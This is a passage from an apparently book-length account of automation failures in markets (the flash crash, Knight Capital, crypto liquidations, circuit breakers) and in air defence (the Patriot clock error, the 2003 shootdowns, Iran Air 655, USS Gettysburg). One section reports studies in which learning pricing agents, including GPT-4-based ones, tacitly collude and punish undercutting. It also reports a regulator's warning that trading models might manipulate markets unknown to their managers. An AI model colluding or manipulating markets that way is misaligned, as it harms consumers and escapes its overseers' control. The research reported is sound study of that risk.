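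A second crisis had meanwhile started in individual shares. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after a sharp price move so that staff could work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some firms then reduced the amount they offered to trade, and many withdrew from the market. Each pause protected the firm but left fewer buyers for everyone else, much as each relay in Spain protected its own power plant but raised the voltage for the others.

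Once the real offers were gone, orders to sell at any price were matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that market makers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) reports that shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later. The crash temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to UC Santa Cruz (2016).

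Most prices had recovered by 3 p.m. That evening the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Smaller deviations didn't qualify, so someone who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price got nothing back. Overriding a machine's decision by cancelling it afterwards is rarely possible elsewhere, but it is possible in trading because a trade that has just happened is largely a matter of records.

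### The dispute over the cause

The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), rejected the emphasis on one seller. It calculated that the seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and did more than half of its selling during the recovery. The official figures are consistent with the second calculation, since they show that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45.

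The program's share of total volume is a misleading measure of its importance, because traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. Up to 2:45, investors who meant to keep their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net and bought only about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, more than the entire difference of about 30,000. Its selling was important but not sufficient on its own, because other investors were also selling far more than usual.

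High-frequency traders attracted most of the public suspicion. In a 2014 version of their study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded that these traders hadn't caused the crash but had worsened it by taking the last offers at each price ahead of slower traders. The more restrained version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2017 reports that the relationship between high-frequency traders' holdings and prices was the same during the crash as on the three days before. On this account, the programs failed because they kept trading as usual when the market was abnormal. High-frequency traders and market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In a summary for the LSE's business blog, the researchers write that high-frequency traders are not just electronic market makers, since they tend to buy just before prices rise and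 sell just before prices fall.

In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with helping to cause the 2010 flash crash by "spoofing", or misleading other traders with large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea doesn't settle whether he caused the crash. Aldrich and colleagues examined the order book millisecond by millisecond and thought it highly unlikely that he did. His orders were far from the current price, and imbalances that deep in the book had almost no relation to later prices. The researchers supported the official account of a stressed market and a badly executed sale, but acknowledged that nobody can rule out that some program reacted to Sarao's orders.

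The researchers also questioned whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed started labeling the reports as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers called this evidence preliminary, and the pause may also have been necessary.

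Menkveld and Yueshen suggest in *The Flash Crash* that trading between Chicago and the share markets broke down, leaving the seller dependent on local buyers. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compare the price falls in five crashes with those their model predicts from the amounts sold. The 2010 fall was larger than predicted and the 1929 fall smaller, which they take as a sign that fast selling causes larger temporary price falls than slow selling.

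The studies are less independent than their number suggests, because the official report drew on an early draft by Kirilenko and colleagues, and Kyle co-wrote two of the studies. None of these explanations requires any program to have malfunctioned.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital's order router malfunctioned. The broker handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, and the router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

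In 2003 Knight Capital stopped using a routing function called Power Peg but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop it once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 programmers wrote code for a new service at the New York Stock Exchange and reused the switch that had once activated Power Peg. The new code was supposed to replace the old, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.

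On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server received orders with the switch turned on and ran Power Peg. It kept sending orders because, although another part of Knight's system had registered that the orders were complete, that information didn't reach the router. As with MCAS, there was no effective limit on how many times the router could repeat the error.

A fault on a Knight Capital server turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing $3.15 billion of others. It lost over $460 million.

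From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff could see a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but the monitoring screen didn't display limits and couldn't stop orders.

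Technicians first tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, but this made things worse because those servers then began to run Power Peg too. The technicians had the authority and the means to disconnect the router, but they had no written procedure for when to do so, and they tried to find the fault while the machine was still trading.

The harm mostly stayed with Knight. The exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, outside investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a competitor the following year. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first enforcement action under a 2010 rule, already in force when the router failed, that required brokers to block erroneous orders before they reached the market. Knight had received a smaller warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million by trading on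 leftover test data. It fixed that problem without considering whether its other systems could send bad orders.

### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

At 4:50 p.m. Washington time on 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on China. US stock markets had closed, but cryptocurrencies trade all day and night. Bitcoin fell about 10% within minutes, and many smaller tokens fell by more than half. Exchanges forcibly closed over $19 billion of positions that traders had opened with borrowed money, according to White's *Anatomy of a crypto meltdown*.

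The main product was the perpetual future, a bet on a price, with no end date. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to bet $10,000 on a rise. A 10% fall would wipe out the $1,000, so the exchange's program closes, or liquidates, the position after a 9% fall, when $100 is left. In a fast market, the program may not find a buyer until the price is down 12%. The trader has then lost $1,200, and somebody else has to cover the $200 beyond the original $1,000.

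Liquidation protects the exchange from one trader's losses, but closing a bet on a rising price means selling. The sale pushes the price down towards the level at which the next trader's position closes, forcing another sale. Buyers might have interrupted this process on 10 October, but offers near the current price fell by more than 80% on major exchanges within minutes.

Faulty price measurements added to the selling. On Binance, the largest exchange, some tokens that should keep a fixed value against another asset fell below it, and the exchange's program liquidated the positions of customers who had used them as collateral. Binance later paid those customers $283 million. Several exchanges also had outages, which left people unable to add money while their positions were being closed.

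Exchanges keep insurance funds to cover shortfalls like the missing $200. Binance used about $188 million from its fund that day. When a fund isn't enough, many exchanges use auto-deleveraging, in which a program closes the positions of winning traders and uses their profits to cover the losses. Most choose whose positions to close first by multiplying a trader's percentage profit by the amount of borrowing, a formula BitMEX introduced. On Hyperliquid, this process closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra estimates that it took between $45.0 million and $51.7 million more from winning traders than was needed to cover the shortfall.

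Auto-deleveraging probably saved some exchanges, and it avoids further selling on the open market. However, traders who bet on a fall eventually have to buy to collect their profit, and when an exchange closes their bets early, it removes those purchases. It can also harm market makers, who often hold coins alongside an equal bet on a fall, so that gains on one cancel losses on the other. If the exchange closes the bet, the market maker is left with falling coins and a reason to sell. Jaupi's *Crypto Derivatives Market Reset After Oct. 10 Crash* describes a report by BitMEX that blamed such a feedback loop for the damage, though BitMEX competes with the exchanges it criticised. Nearly four months after the crash, the largest exchanges were still arguing over responsibility, according to CoinGecko.

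No authority could pause the whole market. *Gone in 60 Seconds*, by the American law firm Seward & Kissel, notes that each crypto exchange has its own halt system or none. If one exchange stops alone, its customers can't trade there while prices keep moving elsewhere, which is roughly what happened during the outages. The cascade ended when there were no more positions to close and buyers returned. Unlike the 2010 crash, it began with real news, and when White wrote her account, bitcoin was still about 13% below its price on the morning of the cascade.

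### Price bands, halts and pre-trade limits

After the 2010 crash, the SEC banned stub quotes. At first, exchanges also paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% in five minutes, but price bands replaced these pauses from 2013. Market-wide halts were introduced after the 1987 crash, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was too small to trigger one. Regulators have since lowered the thresholds, and a fall as large as the S&P 500's that afternoon, more than 8% below the previous close at its low, would now halt trading.

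| US safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Price bands for single shares | A trade would be too far from the average price of the last five minutes (5% for most large companies) | The exchange refuses the trade; if the price stays at the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes at 7% and again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20% |
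| Pre-trade limits | An order is too large, badly priced or apparently a duplicate, or would exceed the firm's credit or capital limit | The broker's system blocks the order before it reaches an exchange |

The bands disrupted trading on 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after a fall in China. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. These funds normally trade close to the value of the shares they own because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, many of the shares had not opened and many of the funds were paused, so traders couldn't compare prices or protect themselves, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Exchanges later changed how they reopen trading after a pause.

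China's experience was worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if a main share index fell 5% and closed the market for the day if the index fell 7%. The market reached both limits on the first day. On the fourth day, 7 January, it closed after about 14 minutes of trading, and regulators suspended the system that evening. Because the second limit was so close to the first, anyone who wanted to sell had reason to do so before the market shut. Economists call this the magnet effect. Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing have shown in a theoretical model that the prospect of a halt can lower prices and increase volatility as the market nears the threshold.

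The wider American thresholds did better in March 2020, when the 7% halt stopped trading on four days as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms found in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, with no significant magnet effect. However, its members were partly judging their own system, and nobody can know how those days would have gone without the halts. The evidence suggests that halts can give people time to return, but that their effectiveness depends heavily on their thresholds and on how trading reopens.

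People can also switch safeguards off. Early on 8 March 2022, junior staff at the London Metal Exchange suspended its price bands for nickel, and the price went above $100,000 a tonne, more than double the previous day's close. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) notes that the rise threatened to exhaust the funds that cover defaults. The exchange stopped nickel trading for a week and cancelled about $12 billion of trades, taking profits from traders who had broken no rule. In 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the exchange £9.2 million and found that suspending the bands had helped prices rise faster.

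Pre-trade limits partly worked at Citigroup in London in May 2022. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares made an entry error and created a $444 billion order. Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the remaining $189 billion went to an execution program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled. European share indices fell briefly. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling and was able to dismiss them all at once. Like Knight's e-mails, these warnings did not automatically stop the trading.

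### Programs that learn to collude

Limits of this kind detect orders that are too large, sent too fast or badly priced, but a learning program can do harm even when every order it sends looks normal. The clearest evidence comes from a 2020 study of shop prices by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello.

One study simulated two firms selling similar products that cost 1 to make. If the firms compete, each charges about 1.47 and earns 0.22 per period. If they act as a monopoly, each charges about 1.92 and earns 0.34. A separate program set each firm's price, choosing among 15 options. Its only input was the pair of prices the firms had charged in the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Each program stored an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation, for a total of 3,375 estimates.

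The programs used Q-learning, a standard method of learning by trial and error. After each period, the program updates one number:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how far one result moves the estimate, and 0.95 is the weight given to future profit. With α at 0.15, an old estimate of 5.00, a profit of 0.30 and a best estimate of 5.20 for the next step, the new estimate is 5.04. At first the program chooses prices mostly at random, and over time it increasingly picks the price with the highest estimate.

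Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through prices. In a representative setting, they earned about 85% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have. With three firms the share fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since programs that learn badly might fail to find the competitive price. The researchers therefore forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both gradually returned to the high price over the next few periods. The undercutter lost more in the price war than it had gained. When the researchers made the programs give future profit much less weight, most of the extra profit disappeared, as one would expect if the threat of punishment was sustaining it.

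In a 2025 study issued through the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji applied the same method to financial trading. Their simulated traders are learning programs that are given an asset's true value and choose how much to buy or sell. Other participants trade at random, and a market maker sets the price after seeing total orders. If the informed traders compete, they trade heavily, which moves the price close to the true value and leaves little profit. Each earns more if they all hold back, because the price stays wrong for longer. The programs learned to hold back, and prices became less informative.

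Two mechanisms produced this. When there was little random trading, the programs learned something like the punishment in Calvano's simulations: they traded aggressively after a price move suggested that one of them had stopped holding back. With a lot of random trading, they couldn't detect cheating, but they still traded too little because of a flaw in how they learned.

Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one 8. If a program tries a large order at an unlucky moment and loses 5, its estimate of what large orders earn drops below 8, so it switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again. If it is lucky and earns 25, it keeps placing large orders until their average result corrects the estimate. The program therefore corrects for good luck but not for bad luck. Luck also affects large orders more, so programs with this flaw all become too cautious, and each benefits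 from the others' caution. Dou and his colleagues call this second mechanism artificial stupidity and the first artificial intelligence.

Critics have objected that such learning is too slow to matter. Calvano's programs needed about 850,000 periods in the representative setting, or more than a year and a half at one price a minute. This objection is strong for shops but weaker for markets where programs act thousands of times a second. A firm can also train its program in a simulator first. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer weakened the objection further in 2024, when they found that pricing agents built on the language model GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred periods.

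Another objection is that learning doesn't inevitably lead to collusion, because the outcome depends on the learning method. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices fell close to the competitive level when programs also updated their estimates for prices they hadn't charged, by calculating what those prices would have earned. But firms have little reason to switch to this method, since it earns them less.

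Real markets also have more competitors, changing conditions and people who revise their programs. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu couldn't see the stations' software, so they inferred from price patterns which stations had adopted pricing software. In places with two stations, profit margins rose only if both had adopted it, and only after about a year, which is consistent with slow learning. For financial trading, the evidence still comes from simulations.

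In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it, and that a model could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely. These simulations are weaker evidence about learned goals, because in all of them the goal was still the profit that a designer had specified, and collusion was a means to it.

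American competition law is poorly suited to pricing programs that learn separately, because a price-fixing case requires an agreement and the firms using them may not have one. Authorities have concentrated on competitors that share software or data. In November 2025 the US Department of Justice proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement would limit the software's use of confidential data from competing landlords. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade.

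The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 that the law instead prohibit certain kinds of pricing program, and that authorities test programs to identify them. An investigator could undercut a program, as Calvano's team did, and see whether it retaliates. This test would catch programs that punish competitors, but would miss the overcautious trading programs that Dou and his colleagues simulated, which keep prices inaccurate without retaliating.

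## Automated air defence

Somebody has to catch a mistake in automated air defence within the seconds or minutes before the missile arrives, because a strike can't be cancelled afterwards as an exchange can cancel a program's mistaken trade. Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx can all fire without a person approving each shot. Like Norbert Wiener's wartime gun predictor, they predict where a target will be, but they also classify the target.

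### From detection to firing

An engagement has five steps: detect, track, classify, assign and fire. The US Army's Patriot system detects an object when radar pulses bounce back from it. The computer joins successive echoes into a track, which gives the object's speed and direction. It classifies the object by comparing the track with stored descriptions of aircraft and missiles. The battery also uses a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a coded radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. If the object counts as hostile, the computer assigns an interceptor to it. The operators can still abort the interceptor in flight.

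The operating mode determines whether the weapon fires when its operator does nothing. In one kind of mode, it fires only if a person approves the shot, and military writers describe that person as "in the loop". In the other, it fires unless a person stops it, and the person is "on the loop".

| System | A person approves each shot | A person can only veto |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Semi-automatic mode: an operator must authorise the launch | Automatic mode: the system fires unless an operator halts it |
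| Aegis, on US Navy cruisers and destroyers | Manual and partly automated settings | "Auto-Special": the ship fires at any track that fits rules the crew has set |
| Phalanx, a ship's last-ditch gun | Manual mode: the gun tracks a target and waits for permission | Automatic mode: the gun fires at anything that fits its criteria |

Phalanx is a feedback controller in the strict sense. Its radar tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the gun adjusts its aim to close the gap between them. The gun's range is only a mile or so. Phalanx identifies targets by their motion, so an object moving fast enough toward the ship can be treated as a target. In February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at chaff, a cloud of metal strips that the battleship USS Missouri had released as a decoy. A few rounds hit the Missouri but hurt nobody.

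Speed is the main reason for letting a machine fire before a person decides. A missile skimming the sea stays below a ship's horizon until it is about 25 km away. At 600 metres a second it arrives 42 seconds later, and the ship's own missile needs part of that time to reach it. Large numbers add to the difficulty, because an operator who takes ten seconds over each decision can handle only six of a dozen missiles that arrive within a minute.

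The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* describes a proposal by the analysts Clark and Gunzinger to stop most missiles 10 to 40 nautical miles out and leave the decisions to autonomous systems. A supersonic missile can cross those distances in under a minute. Existing defences rely on long-range interceptors, which leave time for several shots, but Clark and Gunzinger argue that this approach won't work against a massive barrage.

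John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, accepts in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that such a barrage calls for a high level of automation. But he criticises the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. A contractor's engineer told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little at that altitude could be mistaken for a warhead, and a country under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of error. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. Its automatic mode also gave operators few opportunities to influence a decision short of stopping it.

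### The clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the nearby air base did not fire at it. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

Once the radar has found an object that looks like a Scud, the computer calculates a range gate, the area of sky where the object should appear next. It ignores echoes from anywhere else. It calculates the gate from the object's velocity and the time since the last detection.

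Patriot's clock counted time in whole tenths of a second. To get seconds, the computer multiplied the count by 0.1, which has endless digits in binary, as one-third does in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it dropped the remaining digits, and each tenth of a second came out short by about 0.000000095 seconds.

The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second. The accumulated error was 3,600,000 × 0.000000095, which is about 0.34 seconds. A Scud moving at 2,000 metres a second covers nearly 700 metres in that time. GAO's figures show how the gate drifted:

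| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The last column extends an Israeli measurement of a 20% shift after eight hours. Patriot could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, so the battery at Dhahran had been useless against Scuds for about 80 hours. The shifts in metres depend on the speed assumed for the Scud. Elsewhere GAO gives that speed as 3,750 miles an hour, which would make the final shift about 575 metres and still put the Scud far outside the gate.

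The slow clock caused harm because the software had been only partly repaired, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992. The calculation uses the interval between two times, which is still almost right if both times have the same error. But programmers had introduced a more accurate conversion in only some parts of the software, so the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

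Israeli crews reported the shift to the Army on 11 February, two weeks before the attack. They had attached data recorders to their Patriots, which American commanders refused to do because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Army programmers released a correction on 16 February, and on 21 February the project office warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery that long, because its designers had expected it to move every few hours to avoid detection. Turning the system off and on would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

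Neither kind of operating mode protects against this failure. A person can approve or veto a shot only if the machine presents a target, and the Patriot had lost the target without detecting a fault.

The clock fault explains why the battery did not fire, but the soldiers might have died even if it had. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute between the Army, which credited Patriot with stopping many Scuds, and two MIT scientists, who thought it had stopped very few.

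The new software removed the timing error, and the Army ran an endurance test to look for other faults that build up over time. The same error is not publicly known to have caused any later failure to intercept a missile.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with Scuds, which flew too fast for the semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that the Army came home from the Gulf War "very full of itself" and began to rely on the automatic mode without question, while it cut training and put less experienced people on the crews. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against this.

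In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet and killed both crew members. The Patriot system's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles worldwide and were so broad that a descending jet met them. The Tornado should have answered the battery's IFF query, but its transponder had a fault, most likely in the power supply, that produced no warning in the cockpit. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted IFF mode, but nobody had loaded the codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the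 United States, so the battery's crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They followed the rules for self-defence and launched, so there was a person in the loop. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The urgency came from the computer's false label, which identified the aircraft as a missile heading straight for their radar. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war, so the crew would have had no reason to fire at a track labelled as an aircraft.

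Commanders responded by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until someone had checked the track again and made a launcher ready. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. As the interceptor neared the predicted position, it switched on its own seeker and found a US Navy F/A-18, whose pilot was killed.

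The standby setting was an override, and lifting it amounted to an order to fire. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board later recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, and he doubted that the launch crew knew they had hit an aircraft. In a third incident, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot mistakenly tracked another American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

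The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Defense Department, still judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine did any damage. The board blamed the shootdowns partly on IFF, which performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. It also found that air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". It considered Patriot's largely automatic operation poorly suited to a war in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

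The share of false missile symbols depends partly on the number of friendly sorties. If Patriot mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights would produce about four false missiles alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the missile symbols on the screens would be friendly aircraft. At the same error rate, almost every symbol would be real in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft flying. The software's designers had prepared for that kind of attack, in which trusting the software would have been sensible. By Hawley's count, two of the 11 engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft.

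Hawley puts much of the blame on trust in the system. He predicted the trouble 11 years earlier, so he has a stake in this explanation, but the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system. Trust explains the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the commanders had already stopped trusting the system and then misunderstood the safeguard they had added.

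A general who asked for help after the shootdowns described the operators' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Lisanne Bainbridge had described the same difficulty in cockpits and control rooms. In Hawley's view, a supervised system becomes fully automatic in practice when its crew is poorly trained, regardless of the rules on human control.

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot launched nothing more in that campaign, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so the lack of launches is weak evidence that the fix worked. The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added a further check on decisions to fire, but training did not get much longer. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly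 when events did not follow the script.

### Iran Air 655 and the Soviet false alarm

Patriot misclassified the aircraft, and people accepted the classification. Fifteen years earlier, the crew of an American warship had made the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the Vincennes fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

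The crew thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving at them. Tapes from the ship's Aegis system showed that the aircraft was at about 12,000 feet, climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the data were correct and that sailors had misreported them to the captain. One sailor had read a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to query the area around the airport, where a military aircraft was answering. After that, the crew interpreted what they saw and heard as signs of the attack they expected, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The ship sent most of its radio warnings on a military frequency that an airliner could not receive.

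Correct data can still be hard to use. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so a sailor had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display during a gun battle. Later analysts found that the ships' data link may also have caused confusion. It had given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft far away, which was descending. Anyone who checked the old number would have received alarming data that seemed to show the airliner descending.

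David Carlson, who commanded the frigate USS Sides nearby, watched the same aircraft and decided it was no threat, so a person in the loop could have prevented the disaster. Aegis might not have done better alone, because even in its most automatic setting it fires according to rules that the crew chooses, and the crew of the Vincennes was expecting an F-14.

The investigators recommended better altitude displays, and the Navy set up a research programme on how teams make decisions under stress. No American warship has shot down an airliner since, but other forces have. In 2014 a missile launched from an area held by Russian-backed separatists destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine, killing 298 people. In 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176. Iran's investigators said that the crew had not realigned the battery after moving it, which put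 its bearings out by more than 100 degrees and made an aircraft climbing away from the airport seem to be approaching. *Meaning-less Human Control* examines both cases, along with Iran Air 655 and the Patriot shootdowns, as evidence about the operator's role in targeting decisions.

The best-known case of a person rightly disbelieving a machine is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, with which Paul Scharre begins his account in *Army of None*. Soviet forces were on alert after shooting down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Just after midnight, the satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and it soon reported four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a malfunction, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had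 caused the false alarm. People disagree about how close the world came to war. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch decision would have needed confirmation from other sources, such as ground radar. Others reply that the Soviet leadership was nervous and would have had only minutes to wait for confirmation. Much of what happened in the bunker is known mainly from Petrov's later interviews. Soviet engineers afterwards checked Oko's reports against a satellite in a different orbit. In 1995 Russian radar detected a real rocket, launched from Norway for research, and the operators took it for a possible missile.

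### USS Gettysburg and recent friendly fire

The Defense Science Board wondered in 2005 why the poor performance of IFF had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. The US military has since introduced a newer encrypted version, Mode 5, but a similar weakness has reappeared.

On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking the ships with drones and missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two crew members ejected before the missile struck, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the next jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the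 cruiser had also targeted a third aircraft. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes.

The ship had an automatic safeguard against this. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that the Gettysburg's missile system queries a target before any shot and will not fire if it gets a valid Mode 5 reply. A valid reply proves that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is ambiguous, which is also why the Tornado's crew died. It can mean an enemy, a broken transponder or, as on the Gettysburg, a fault in the ship's own equipment.

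The Gettysburg's IFF had failed repeatedly during the voyage, and the sailors on duty did not know it wasn't working. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was also having problems. Sailors thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed. Any one of these sources might have corrected the others, but all of them were impaired that night.

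The captain decided to fire, and the investigation held him responsible. It found that the decision was wrong given everything available to him, although he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain it. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. The public summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists only human causes, such as too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, which left little time for joint training. But officers told reporters that the IFF problem involved Aegis software on ships across the fleet, so another captain could have faced the same false picture.

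The Navy has spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives. When it released the investigation in December 2025, an officer said the software repairs were still under way. The Navy blacked out many of the report's conclusions, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether the repairs address the causes.

The German frigate Hessen had similar trouble in February 2024, when it fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea after failing to identify it. Both missiles malfunctioned and the drone flew on.

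Two friendly-fire incidents in 2026 may have had little to do with automation. During the first days of the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed Kuwaiti air defences, which suggested a ground battery. Two days later, The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) relayed reports that a Kuwaiti fighter jet had shot them down. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December, during Iranian drone and missile attacks near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. If the early accounts are right, aircrews made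 both mistakes, so a count of friendly-fire losses would overstate the role of automatic batteries.

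## Automated debt decisions in Australia: Robodebt

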